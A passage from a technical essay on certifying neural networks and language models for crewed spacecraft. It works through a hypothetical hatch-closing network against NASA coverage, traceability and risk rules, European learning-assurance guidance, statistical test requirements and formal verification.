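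Losing traceability matters because reviewers use it to find behaviour that nobody asked for. NASA requires software assurance staff to confirm that the code does nothing beyond its design and requirements. In conventional code, reviewers can spot an unexplained function because its lines have no link to the design or requirements. A network, however, might have learned to treat the hum of a particular fan as a sign that all is well because the fan was running in most of the harmless records, and reviewers could not find this by inspecting its files.

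As a partial substitute, NASA's AI guidance recommends tracing the datasets, model versions, training settings and test results, so that the team can rebuild the network and identify the records that produced it. An investigator could use those files to check how often the fan was running, but only after suspecting that the fan mattered.

The rules also do not make clear whether a network's weights count as code or as data, so the same network could fall under either of two rules depending on its file format. If a tool exports the trained network as a source-code file with the weights written into it, it seems to fall under the rule on automatically generated code, which requires the same standards and processes as hand-written code. If the flight computer loads the weights from a separate file, they look more like loaded data, for which the project manager must develop acceptance tests covering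 nominal and off-nominal scenarios. The rule on loaded data suits a network better because it concerns behaviour, but NASA sets no number of scenarios and no pass mark, the two things a certifier of a learned component most needs.

### Full coverage of a two-neuron network

NASA requires safety-critical software to have 100 per cent test coverage, measured by modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A condition is a single true-or-false expression in the code. A decision combines one or more conditions to choose what the program does next. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision while the other conditions are held fixed.

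Suppose a programmer writes a rule that closes the hatch if the pressure is falling by more than 0.6 kPa a minute and the temperature is falling by less than 1 °C a minute. Three tests are enough for full MC/DC coverage. In the first, the pressure falls by 1.2 kPa a minute, the temperature is steady, and the hatch closes. In the second, the temperature is still steady but the pressure falls by only 0.1 kPa a minute, and the hatch stays open. In the third, the pressure falls by 1.2 kPa a minute and the temperature by 3 °C a minute, and the hatch again stays open. Together, the tests show that each condition can change the result on its own. The rule is crude, since it would ignore any leak in a cabin cooling by 1 °C a minute or more. But full coverage requires a test with a cabin cooling that fast, and the person who writes it may notice the flaw.

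Now replace the rule with a neural network of two neurons. Let p be the fall in pressure in kPa a minute and c the fall in temperature in °C a minute. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero:

a = max(0, p − kc − 0.6)

b = max(0, 0.6 − p + kc)

The network closes the hatch if a − b is greater than zero. The weight k, which is set during training, determines how much of the pressure drop the network attributes to cooling. A good value is 0.35, because pressure drops by 0.35 kPa for each degree of cooling. If the training records included no cabins that were cooling, training might leave k at zero.

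Two tests are enough to give the team 100 per cent MC/DC coverage. In a slow leak, p is 1.2 and c is 0, so a is 0.6, b is 0 and the hatch closes. In a quiet cabin, p is 0.1 and c is 0, so a is 0, b is 0.5 and the hatch stays open. The code contains three comparisons, one in each neuron to check whether the total is negative and one at the end. Each comparison is a decision with a single condition, and the two tests make every comparison come out both ways.

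Because c is zero in both tests, the results are the same whether k is 0 or 0.35. If a cabin with no leak cools by 4 °C a minute, its pressure falls by 1.4 kPa a minute. With k at 0.35, a is 0, b is 0.6 and the hatch stays open. With k at 0, a is 0.8, b is 0 and the hatch closes even though there is no leak. The two versions differ only in the value of k, and the same tests give both full coverage, because coverage measures which instructions ran, regardless of the numbers they used.

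A larger network mostly runs the same few instructions more often. According to Cofer, full coverage is therefore too easy to reach, and it cannot reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data. Full coverage would not expose a conventional rule that left out temperature either, but anyone reading the rule could see that temperature is absent. A reader could spot that k is zero in a network of two neurons, but could not do the same with a million weights. Coverage remains a good check on the program that performs the arithmetic, where one misplaced index could corrupt every answer.

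For conventional code, coverage below 100 per cent is often the most useful result. NASA gives four possible explanations: a missing requirement, a missing test, dead code that the software does not need, or code that only runs in another configuration. Each calls for action by the project manager. Technical Authorities must also approve any deviation from 100 per cent, and assurance staff need a risk assessment explaining why full coverage is impossible. The hatch network has full coverage, so even the version that shuts the hatch on a cooling cabin would pass without triggering any of these steps.

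NASA accepts in its AI guidance that traditional code coverage does not apply to neural networks, and suggests showing instead that each component of the network affects the outputs. This adds little for the two-neuron network, because the results are the same for the sound version and the faulty one. Switching off the first neuron lowers the score in the slow leak from 0.6 to 0 and the hatch stays open, so that neuron passes. Switching off the second raises the score in the quiet cabin from −0.5 to 0, and the hatch stays open as before. The second neuron never affects the hatch, so whether it passes depends on whether the score counts as an output.

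A stricter tester could require tests to cover every combination of neurons switched on and off. For 100 neurons reading a camera image, that could mean up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

### Complexity, timing and the rules that do fit

The limit on complexity has the same weakness as the coverage rule. NASA requires safety-critical components to have a cyclomatic complexity of 15 or lower. This measure counts the independent paths through the source code, and for simple code it is one more than the number of branches. A basic program for running a network needs a loop over layers, a loop over neurons, a loop over weights and a comparison with zero, so it scores 5 whether the network has two neurons or two billion. Developers must explain why they could not simplify a component that scores above 15, but making the network larger does not trigger that requirement.

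Timing is one of the few areas where a learned component can be easier to certify than ordinary code. A simple network does the same arithmetic for every input, so its running time barely varies, while the running time of a conventional program that searches until it finds an answer is harder to bound. NPR 7150.2D has no separate requirement for worst-case timing, only a rule that software must respond in time to prevent a hazardous event. NASA's *Software Certification in Human-Rated Missions*, Topic 8.29 of the handbook, says teams should present the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the program can take on its flight computer, and analyse interference between processor cores where relevant. The topic's sample safety case also includes processor use below 80 per cent at maximum load.

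Language models are different because they produce answers piece by piece, so longer answers take longer. The team would have to cap the length and show that a truncated answer is harmless. For example, a reply cut off between "close the hatch" and "unless someone is in the doorway" would be worse than no reply.

Several other Class A design rules work well for learned components. Safety-critical software must detect accidental changes to its memory, and a checksum over the weights does this for a network. It must also check that the necessary conditions hold before carrying out a hazardous command, and ordinary code can do that after the network has produced its output. No single software event may initiate an identified hazard, so a single network output must not be enough to close the hatch on someone.

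Unit tests must also be repeatable. A network with frozen weights can meet this rule, even though NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the "dynamic and probabilistic nature" of AI with conventional deterministic software. Such a network normally gives the same output for the same input on the same computer, and teams can turn off the deliberate randomness in language models. It remains uncertain how the network will respond to untested inputs.

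NASA requires projects to verify purchased software to the same level as custom software, and to plan regular reviews of vendor-reported defects. Topic 8.25 adds that projects should document the source, licensing and representativeness of every dataset. The hatch team can do this because it collected its own pressure records, but a vendor that trained a general language model on much of the internet may be unable or unwilling to. Missing dataset records mattered little for Perseverance's routes, because engineers checked the routes before the rover moved.

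### The space station's rules for computer control

NPR 7150.2D does not cover much of the software on the International Space Station because it does not apply retroactively to software that NASA began before March 2022, when the directive took effect. NASA's *Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements* (SSP 50038) sets the minimum requirements for the station's computer-controlled systems. NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) applies alongside it to all new work on the station.

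SSP 50038 covers both flight computers and the facilities where participants develop and maintain flight software. On a plain reading, those facilities include a ground computer that trains a network for use in the station's control systems. Beyond the station, NASA names SSP 50038 among the standards for certifying human-rated software and lists incomplete implementation of SSP 50038's safety-critical requirements as a possible cause of hazards.

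Teams show compliance through certification records and tests of the control system. These rules don't seem to cover a learned component that controls nothing, such as the language model that drafts reports for the station's Russian crew, but they would cover one that closed a hatch. Rules about computer control can restrict the commands that reach a valve or a hatch motor, and they are just as useful when a network issues those commands, but they provide no way to establish that the network was right about a leak.

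### NASA's guidance on AI

The handbook has two topics on AI itself. NASA summarizes the engineering one, Topic 7.25, by saying that AI "is implemented in software and governed by software development processes." A project therefore cannot avoid the Class A rules by claiming that its network is not software.

The assurance topic, 8.25, goes further and contains three statements that are hard to reconcile. First, NASA recommends that projects "limit AI use to non-safety-critical applications" until agency policy evolves. It makes an exception where the appropriate authority has approved risk controls and a documented safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Second, NASA tells managers that "No provable means yet exists to certify AI/ML for safety-critical roles" and that they must maintain human oversight and independent verification.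 Third, it tells them: "You can use AI as safety critical code". In that case the project must develop and vet its plan for development, training and testing, and be able to explain why it is using AI and whether the AI will act with or without other checks.

How far the three statements conflict depends on what "provable" means. If it means a mathematical guarantee, NASA has none for most complex conventional software either, and certifies that software on accumulated evidence. The statements would then describe a cautious default and a way to earn an exception. If it means only an accepted method, the authority that approves the safety case has nothing to measure the case against. NASA puts the remark under the words "Operational confidence remains limited", which suggests the second meaning. The guidance also does not name that authority.

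NASA's guidance also has smaller conflicts. NASA tells managers that AI must satisfy every requirement in NPR 7150.2, but a few lines later tells them that traditional code coverage, which is one of those requirements, does not apply. It tells them to maintain human oversight, but also lets projects choose an arrangement that leaves people out of the loop. The hatch team would need that arrangement if the software is to protect an unconscious crew. Some of these conflicts may come from editing rather than policy. NASA describes the topic as an expansion of earlier guidance, and the page repeats one list of expectations for managers word for word.

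One clear and useful piece of the advice is that projects should use AI only where programmers cannot write deterministic rules or the problem is inherently statistical. By that test, the hatch team should not use AI to detect fast leaks but could use it to recognise an injured astronaut in a camera image.

Topic 8.29 lists the evidence needed to certify software for crewed missions, and four of its items concern AI. NASA expects approval data for every use of AI in flight software before deployment. Projects must demonstrate that the displayed confidence levels are correct for all critical AI decisions and predictions. They must manage AI in critical software transparently, and their AI systems must generate warnings and recommendations for anomalies that could lead to hazards. NASA sets no thresholds for any of these items. The list also includes MC/DC coverage and complexity results, with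 no adjustment for learned components.

The item on confidence is the most demanding, because a network can test well and still display the wrong number. Suppose the hatch network correctly identifies 99 per cent of leaks and 99 per cent of harmless events, and half the records in its test set are leaks. For that test set, a display of "leak, 99 per cent confident" is correct. But if only one in 1,000 suspicious events in flight is a real leak, then among 100,000 such events the network flags 99 of the 100 leaks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, so the correct figure is 9 per cent. To display it, the team needs to know how often leaks happen on that spacecraft, which they can't learn from more testing on the original records.

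Teams should also check the cross-references in Topic 8.29 before relying on them. The topic cites SWE-055 as the requirement for two-way traceability and SWE-190 as the one for worst-case timing, but in NPR 7150.2D, SWE-055 is about validating requirements and SWE-190 is about measuring code coverage.

### What "should" binds

NASA's directives and standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. NASA describes the handbook as practical guidance for meeting NPR 7150.2 and NASA-STD-8739.8, the software assurance standard, so the handbook's Topic 8.25 does not prohibit a programme from flying safety-critical AI without an approved safety case. Even where the handbook uses "must" or "mandatory", a practice is binding only if a directive or standard requires it. MC/DC coverage is compulsory because NPR 7150.2D requires it with a "shall". None of that directive's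 requirements sets the 80 per cent limit on processor use or calls for correct confidence displays.

Handbook guidance can still become binding. Under NASA-STD-8719.29, the Technical Authorities can impose additional requirements on a particular system, so they could make an AI safety case compulsory for one spacecraft without changing any agency-wide rule. They also decide whether to grant relief from requirements. A project seeking relief must submit its reasons and a risk evaluation. Where human safety is at stake, NASA also requires the people who would bear the risk, or their official spokesperson, to formally agree to it. Officials weighing such a request for a neural network would very likely consult Topic 8.25.

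The hatch team may need relief from fewer rules than expected. Its network meets the coverage and complexity limits as written, so neither rule would require the team to go to the Technical Authorities. The traceability rule would, because the team cannot supply two of the six links. Formal scrutiny of a learned component may therefore be limited to reviewing a request for relief from a record-keeping rule, and reviewers could easily treat the missing links as a gap in the paperwork.

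NASA has not changed this position in 2026. NASA (2026) promoted the handbook in May as an "AI-ready" resource, but the phrase refers to an electronic format that suits generative AI tools. The binding documents are due for revision. NPR 7150.2D expires on 8 March 2027, and NASA has accepted numerous comments on the human-rating standard to address in a future edition. The table sets out the position under the current documents.

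| Requirement | Usual evidence | Gap for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Single failure tolerance (4.3.1) | Failure analysis, fault tree, a working backup | Copies of one network fail together, and no approved standards or margins offer another route |
| Mitigation of hazardous software behaviour (4.3.5) | Fault injection; tests of inhibits, monitors and crew controls | Compliance is possible, but the evidence has to come from outside the network |
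| Fault detection and recovery (4.3.6, 4.3.7) | Watchdog timers, range checks, fault injection | These checks miss a plausible wrong answer |
| Operation without Earth (4.3.9) | Tests with the radio link off | None for a network on board, unless its safety depends on monitoring from the ground |
| Crew control and override (4.4.1, 4.4.2) | Displays, controls, crew trials | Small, if the override acts after the network; the states in which handover is dangerous may be unknown |
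| Manual flight control (4.5.1) | Piloted simulations, handling ratings | Serious if a network sits between the stick and the thrusters |
| Two-way traceability (SWE-052) | Linked records from hazards to code and tests | No links from requirements through the design to the weights |
| 100 per cent MC/DC coverage (SWE-219) | Coverage report | A network can reach 100 per cent in a few tests, however it behaves |
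| Complexity of 15 or less (SWE-220) | Score from an analysis tool | The score is low for a network of any size |
| Response in time (SWE-134) | Worst-case timing on the flight computer | Little for a simple network; language models need a cap on length |
| Tests of loaded data (SWE-193) | Acceptance tests in nominal and off-nominal scenarios | No number of scenarios and no pass mark |
| Station computer control (SSP 50038) | Certification records, tests of the control system | Limits on commands, but no method for judging what a network has recognised |
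| AI safety case (Topic 8.25, guidance) | Approved safety case, vetted plan | No acceptance criteria and no named authority |
| AI evidence for crewed missions (Topic 8.29, guidance) | Approval data, correct confidence displays, transparency, warnings | No thresholds |

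## Producing evidence that a learned component is reliable enough

NASA requires acceptance tests for the data a flight computer loads but sets no pass mark. The hatch team therefore needs a way of building and testing the network that makes the results believable, and a threshold the results must meet. Aviation regulators and European space agencies have written a good deal about building and testing. The threshold has to come from NASA's limits on the chance of losing a crew, and the result is discouraging for one half of the hatch's job.

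### The guidance and its limits

EASA calls its method for building confidence in a learned component "learning assurance" and set out the objectives in a March 2024 concept paper. A proposed third issue of the paper, on which EASA took comments until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which applies rules that people have written. These papers are guidance, and binding rules are further off. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the regulations the agency proposed in November 2025 as only the first step of its rulemaking.

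SAE International and EUROCAE, which write engineering standards for aviation, have run a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its standard will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. According to the committee's slides for a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (SAE International & EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

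The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. It also goes no higher than assurance level C, which aviation uses for failures that may injure people but are not expected to kill anyone. A team whose hazard analysis finds a worse outcome cannot use the draft.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. The agency wants to start with low-risk uses and learn from them. It also separates "learned" AI, which the designer freezes before flight, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and expects to need different methods for each. The hatch network should be frozen, because if it kept learning on the way to Mars, every test from before launch would have been run on a different version of it.

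The space counterpart is the *Machine learning handbook*, published on 15 November 2024 by ECSS, the body through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry agree common standards. The handbook excludes category A software, which performs a potentially catastrophic function with nothing else in place to compensate for its failure. Category B software may perform the same function if it is backed by a hardware safeguard, a category A software safeguard or an operating procedure. The handbook could therefore cover the hatch network, but only if one of these would let the crew survive the network's mistakes.

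None of these texts would allow a learned component to be a crew's only protection against a catastrophe. A team that followed every step in them would have respectable evidence but would still not have a certificate.

### Data that a reviewer can check

Engineers often draw software development as a V. The left side goes from requirements down to code, and the right side goes up through tests, with each level of testing checking a level of requirements. EASA extends the V into a W for learned components. In the middle of the W, the team trains the network and tests it on data. The team then converts the network for the aircraft's computer (the second downstroke) and tests the converted version (the last upstroke).

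Before training begins, the team writes requirements for the data. These requirements cover accuracy and resolution, where each record came from, how people label it, how the team protects it from corruption, and how complete and independent the datasets must be. For the hatch, each pressure record should list the sensor that produced it, the size of the hole and who labelled it a leak.

The completeness requirement would have exposed the fault in the two-neuron network, which ignored temperature because its training records contained no cooling cabins. EASA suggests dividing the operating envelope into boxes and counting the records in each. If a team divided the fall in pressure and the fall in temperature into ten steps each, the grid would have 100 boxes. All the training records would fall in the column for no cooling, leaving the other 90 boxes empty. A reviewer could find the fault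 from this grid even in a network with a million weights, where inspecting the weights would not reveal it.

The number of records this method needs grows quickly with the number of parameters. Five parameters give 100,000 boxes, and 100 records in each would take 10 million records. The method does not work for camera images, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, produced a selection grid of methods for the problem. EASA interprets the results to mean that teams must judge completeness case by case, with a lot of expert work.

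The team then splits its records three ways. It fits the weights to the training set, uses the validation set to choose between designs, and keeps the test set for the final evaluation. ECSS mentions splits such as 80-10-10 per cent for small collections and 98-1-1 for collections above a million records. Keeping the test records fully separate from the other two sets matters more than the exact percentages.

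Test data can easily end up too similar to training data. If the team simulates 100 leaks, cuts each into 1,000 short records, shuffles all 100,000 and sets a tenth aside for testing, nearly every test record will have a neighbour in the training set from the same leak, a second earlier or later. The network can then score well by recognising leaks from the training set. The team should split the data by leak, or better by spacecraft, before cutting it into records.

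ECSS also advises using the test set only once, and EASA warns that changing the network after testing may invalidate the set. A team that tests several networks on the same records and submits one that passes may be submitting a poor network that passed by luck. If each poor network has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, a team that tries twenty of them has a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass, assuming that the networks' mistakes are unrelated.

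### Training records and the limits of theory

EASA asks applicants to keep the curves that show error falling during training, to record the settings and computers they used, and to show that they can reproduce the process. Reproducing training is difficult because it usually starts from random weights and, as ECSS points out, can produce a different model each time even with the same data.

Variation between training runs is useful evidence. For example, if no record shows any cooling, changing k, the two-neuron network's weight for cooling, changes none of its answers on those records, so training never moves k from its random starting value. Ten training runs then give ten values of k with identical scores. EASA's objective on the stability of the learning algorithm covers changes in the data or the starting point. It would expose this problem, provided that the team compares what the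 ten networks do in a cooling cabin as well as their scores.

Statisticians have a theory of how far performance on the training data can differ from performance in service, a difference they call the generalisation gap. EASA wants applicants to put a number on it. One classical bound states that, with probability 1 − δ, the gap G satisfies

G < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training records and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that this type of network could label in every possible way. It measures how much the network could memorise.

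For a modest network with d of 1,000, trained on 100,000 records with δ set at 0.05, the bound is 0.23. Even if the network made no mistakes in training, the bound would not rule out an error rate of almost a quarter. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 million records. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to testing on a large separate set as an alternative that ignores the network's complexity. The evidence of reliability then depends heavily on that set.

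### Noise, radiation and the version that flies

A component can have a good average score and still perform badly in part of its operating envelope. EASA therefore asks for tests of stability under ordinary sensor noise, then for tests at the edges and corners of the envelope, with inputs outside it, and with "adversarial" inputs designed to cause errors. Adversarial tests are worth running even for a cabin pressure sensor, which nobody is likely to attack, because they find places where a small change in input flips the answer, and sensor noise may eventually cause such a change.

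ECSS recommends testing important groups of cases separately. Suppose one leak in five also cuts a sensor cable. A random set of 300 leaks would contain only about 60 of these, and the network could fail on several of them and still score well overall. The team should collect a full set of leaks with a failed sensor and hold the network to the same standard on it.

In space, radiation can also flip single bits in memory. ECSS suggests deliberately flipping bits in the weights to test the effect. In the two-neuron network, k is 0.35. If it is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping one particular bit changes it to about 10³⁸. Even slight cooling of the cabin then outweighs any pressure drop, so the hatch stays open during any leak that cools the cabin, as fast leaks do. A checksum over the weights would catch this error, and the bit-flip test shows whether the checksum works and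 how quickly.

The network that flies is also rarely identical to the one the team trained. Flight computers are slow, so engineers shrink networks by removing connections or rounding the weights. Rounding k to the nearest quarter turns 0.35 into 0.25, and the network would then close the hatch when a sound cabin cools by more than 6 °C a minute. ECSS advises repeating the whole evaluation on the shrunken network and testing again on the flight hardware. EASA adds that the team should set in advance how far the converted network's outputs may differ from the original's.

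### Recognising the unfamiliar

The team still has to build the hatch software's ability to answer "cannot tell". EASA has a separate requirement to detect unfamiliar inputs. It describes a test for any detector, which should give data from inside the envelope a high probability of being familiar and data from outside a low one.

When there are only a few sensors, a range check can catch many unfamiliar inputs. If no training record showed a cabin cooling by more than 1 °C a minute, the software can withhold a decision on one that does. Another method compares the networks from the ten training runs. All ten give the same answer for a cabin at steady temperature. For a sound cabin that cools by 4 °C a minute, those with k below 0.2 close the hatch while the others leave it open, and this disagreement is a warning that the input may be unfamiliar. The method fails if all ten networks miss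 the same thing, for example because none of them receives data from a microphone.

A detector can also raise false alarms. If it checks one reading a second and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises 864 false warnings a day, and the crew will switch it off. Tuning it to raise fewer warnings makes it miss more unfamiliar inputs. Nobody can measure its miss rate on unforeseen events, because a test set contains only the unfamiliar inputs that a tester thought of. I would call the detector the weakest part of learning assurance if the hatch had to rely on it alone.

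### Few real leaks to learn from

Cabin leaks are rare. The best known killed the three cosmonauts of Soyuz 11 in 1971, when a valve opened before re-entry. In 1997 a cargo ship struck the Mir space station, and the crew cut cables running through a hatchway to seal off the punctured module. In 2018 the crew of the International Space Station found a hole about 2 millimetres wide in a docked Soyuz and patched it. These events involved different spacecraft and sensors, and there are too few of them to train or test a neural network.

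ECSS acknowledges that real data are seldom available for space projects, because the mission has not flown or the owner will not share the data, so teams combine several kinds. Simulated data come from a model of the spacecraft. Augmented data are altered copies of real records. Laboratory data come from real equipment on the ground, which is slow to run and never fully reproduces the conditions in space.

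Using the formula for air escaping through a hole, a laptop can simulate a million leaks overnight. A 2-millimetre hole in the hypothetical 100 cubic metre cabin lowers the pressure by about 0.04 kPa a minute, roughly the drop caused by cooling the air by a tenth of a degree. Whether the network can tell a leak from cooling depends on fans, sunlight, sensor drift and people breathing, all of which the simulator's author must remember to include. A network can also learn to rely on quirks of the simulator, such as slightly too regular noise, and then perform poorly on real data that lacks them.

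The two bodies differ slightly on what data the final test may include. EASA would ideally use real data, adding synthetic data where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the limits of flight. ECSS would keep augmented data out of the test set. For the hatch, a sensible division is to train on simulations, test for missed leaks in a vacuum chamber, and test for unwanted closures on recordings from real cabins. Three leaks a day through a valve in a full-size mock-up would produce 300 in 100 days, which a programme could manage.

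### Where the limit comes from

NASA's commercial crew programme, which buys flights to the space station from companies, limits the risk of losing the crew to 1 in 500 for ascent, 1 in 500 for descent and 1 in 270 for a whole mission of 210 days. These limits are policy choices about how much risk to accept, and NASA accepts more for missions to the Moon. The space shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

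The limit is 37 in 10,000 for the whole mission and 20 in 10,000 each for ascent and descent. A company that used its full allowance for ascent and descent would already be at 40 in 10,000, over the whole-mission limit, before counting seven months in orbit. So the limits force trade-offs between phases and among the functions within each phase.

Analysts break the total risk down into accident sequences, each starting with an event such as a debris strike. They multiply the event's probability by the chance that each safeguard then fails, and add up the results to estimate the total. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the programme improves whatever contributes most or reallocates some of the allowed risk from a function that can spare it. Before the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Dragon in 2020, NASA estimated the total risk at 1 in 276, with strikes by small meteoroids and debris among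 the largest contributors.

Such estimates can be badly wrong. Richard Feynman, the physicist who served on the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Every function's share of the risk therefore needs supporting evidence.

Suppose the hatch is allowed a 1 in 10,000 probability per mission of a missed isolation and the same probability of an unwanted closure, although NASA has set no such figures. Together they would use about a twentieth of a 1 in 270 limit, which is a generous share for a single function.

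### Three hundred leaks

If a component fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident that p is below the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. Engineers call this the rule of three.

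Suppose leaks large enough to need the hatch occur on 1 mission in 100, and missing one always kills the crew. The probability of a fatal miss is then 1/100 times the chance of missing a leak, so keeping it to 1 in 10,000 per mission means missing at most 1 leak in 100. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 leaks without a miss, or about 300 by the rule of three.

Requiring a perfect score is harsh because a good component can fail a trial by chance. The team can allow a few misses if it runs more trials and decides beforehand how many to allow.

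| Misses allowed | Leak trials needed | Chance that a component missing 1 leak in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

All three rows give 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 100. For comparison, ECSS's rule of thumb is that a classifier performs very well if its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, is above 0.9, though ECSS adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. A hatch network with that score could miss one leak in ten.

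The calculation assumes 1 leak in 100 missions. If the true rate were 1 in 10, the network could miss no more than 1 leak in 1,000, and the team would need 3,000 trials. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty hole sizes tested ten times each may behave more like 30 trials than 300, and 30 trials without a miss support only a miss rate of 1 in 10. The test leaks must also resemble the ones that will happen in flight. A vacuum chamber gives some assurance of that, and a simulator much less.

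### Eighty-two thousand years

Unwanted closures are different because the software could make one at any moment of the mission. If a mission lasts 24,000 hours (1,000 days, roughly a trip to Mars and back) and every unwanted closure kills someone, the allowance of 1 in 10,000 is 0.0001/24,000, or about 4 in a billion per hour. The rule of three then requires 3 divided by that rate, or about 720 million hours (82,000 years), without an unwanted closure.

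People have lived on the International Space Station continuously for 26 years. If the team could replay every pressure reading from those years and the network never commanded the hatch to close, the result would support a rate of at most about 13 such commands per million hours, roughly 3,000 times the allowed rate.

Assuming that every closure is fatal is pessimistic, since usually nobody would be in the way. But even if only 1 closure in 100 killed someone, the team would still need 820 years, plus evidence for the 1-in-100 figure. An independent device that stops the door would reduce the requirement with far less effort.

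Computers could simulate the 720 million hours. At one reading a second, that is 2.6 trillion readings, which hardware evaluating a million a second would finish in a month. But this would show only how the network behaves in the simulator. Unwanted closures at a rate of a few in a billion hours will come from rare combinations, such as a failing sensor during a fire drill with the heating off, and a simulator produces those at the right frequency only if its author knew how often they occur.

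Conventional software could not pass this test either. ECSS cites a probability below one in a billion per flight hour as an example of the requirements for catastrophic events on aircraft, and no manufacturer flies for a billion hours before certification. Engineers reach such figures for hardware by combining the measured failure rates of independent parts. For software, they rely on written requirements, traceability, review and tests of the code's structure. It would be unfair to hold a network to a statistical standard that nobody applies to ordinary code, but a network lacks most of that other evidence. Its defenders therefore need either the 82,000 years or a different kind of argument.

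### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification is one such argument. A tool proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. In the two-neuron network, for example, the first neuron's output minus the second's always equals p − kc − 0.6, where p and c are the falls in pressure and temperature per minute. The hatch closes if the result is above zero.

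The property to prove is that the hatch stays open in a cabin without a leak. In such a cabin, the fall in pressure p comes from cooling and is 0.35c, give or take 0.1 for sensor noise. With k at 0.35, the result is at most 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 for any c, which proves the property for infinitely many cases at once. With k at 0, the result can reach 0.35c − 0.5, which is above zero once the cabin cools by more than about 1.4 °C a minute. The proof then fails, and the tool returns a cooling cabin as a counterexample. Two tests with full code coverage missed this fault.

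Larger networks are harder to verify because the number of on/off combinations of neurons grows exponentially, to around 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Verification tools avoid checking most of these combinations by putting straight-line bounds on each neuron's output, and they split a case in two only where the bounds are too loose to decide it.

A well-known test case of that size comes from aircraft collision avoidance. The FAA notes that the newest standards, known as ACAS X, use risk models developed through machine learning. Researchers compressed the drone version into 45 networks of 300 neurons each, and current tools can prove many properties of these networks, often within seconds. One such property is that the network will advise a turn when another aircraft is close and dead ahead.

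In 2024, ECSS judged verification difficult for any nontrivial network, and EASA regarded verification methods as promising but limited to local evaluations. A local proof shows that small changes to one input do not alter the network's answer. By 2025, VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, included image classifiers with several million weights. Tools typically had to determine whether changing every pixel by one or two brightness levels out of 255 could change the label. Results for networks of that size are useful evidence of stability, but each covers only one image.

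A pressure network for the hatch would be no larger than the collision-avoidance networks, so its size need not stop the team from proving that no combination of readings in a sound cabin closes the hatch. The proof would replace the 82,000 years for the part of the problem it covers. It would hold only if the description of a sound cabin is right, including the 0.1 for noise, and it would not cover broken sensors, though the team could write further properties for those. The team could not write such properties for the camera network that looks for an injured astronaut, because nobody can write "contains an injured astronaut" as a condition on pixels.

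### Language models and consistent answers

A team might want to give the decision to a general language model, which could read the sensor values, look at the camera images and explain itself to the crew. The leading models would do well on many simple tests. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google measured how steady such performance is. They used 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The similarly named *Humanity's Last Exam* collects expert-level questions.

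The five best of the 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when the researchers counted a question as correct only if a model got it right consistently, over repeated tries and on close variants. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks show a model's best performance but not its worst.

A certifier should care mainly about the second figure. An error rate of 14 per cent is fourteen times the limit of 1 missed leak in 100 for the hatch. The comparison is rough, because the questions favour known weaknesses and have nothing to do with air leaks. The result also affects how to count trials. A team that tests a language model on 300 leaks, describing each in one way and asking once, learns little about how the model responds when a display uses different units or a crew member words the question differently.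 The team should describe each leak in several ways, test it several times, and count it as a miss if any attempt fails.

Asking the model several times in flight and taking a majority vote would reduce random errors. If errors were independent, a best-of-three vote would cut a 3 per cent error rate to about 0.3 per cent. Perception errors are less likely to be independent, because a model that mistakes an astronaut for a storage bag will probably do so again when given the same picture. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in the study, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. The doorway camera is also the input for which the hatch most needs a learned component.

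## Limiting the AI with independent monitors and backups

The hatch team cannot run its network for 82,000 years, and it can prove how the network behaves only for readings it can describe. NASA accepts that the absence of hazardous behaviour is very hard to prove in any complex software, so clause 4.3.5 requires a way to limit the damage. The method depends on the phase of flight and the time to effect. The clause does not distinguish between code that people wrote and behaviour that came from training, so a team can start from what engineers already know about containing conventional software.

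### Starliner and Nauka

Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. It was supposed to read the time from its rocket late in the countdown, but did so too early and set its mission clock about 11 hours wrong. After the capsule separated from the rocket, its software acted as though the flight had reached a different stage. It missed the engine burn that should have put the capsule into orbit and fired the small thrusters so often to hold a precise attitude that too little propellant remained to reach the space station. Controllers had trouble getting a command through, but eventually ordered a burn that put the capsule into a stable orbit.

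The failure led engineers to review the rest of the code while Starliner was still in flight, and they found a second error. The capsule drops its service module before re-entry, and the software would have fired the wrong thrusters on the discarded module, which might then have struck the capsule. Engineers sent up corrected code a few hours before landing. NASA concluded that intervention from the ground had prevented the loss of the vehicle in both cases.

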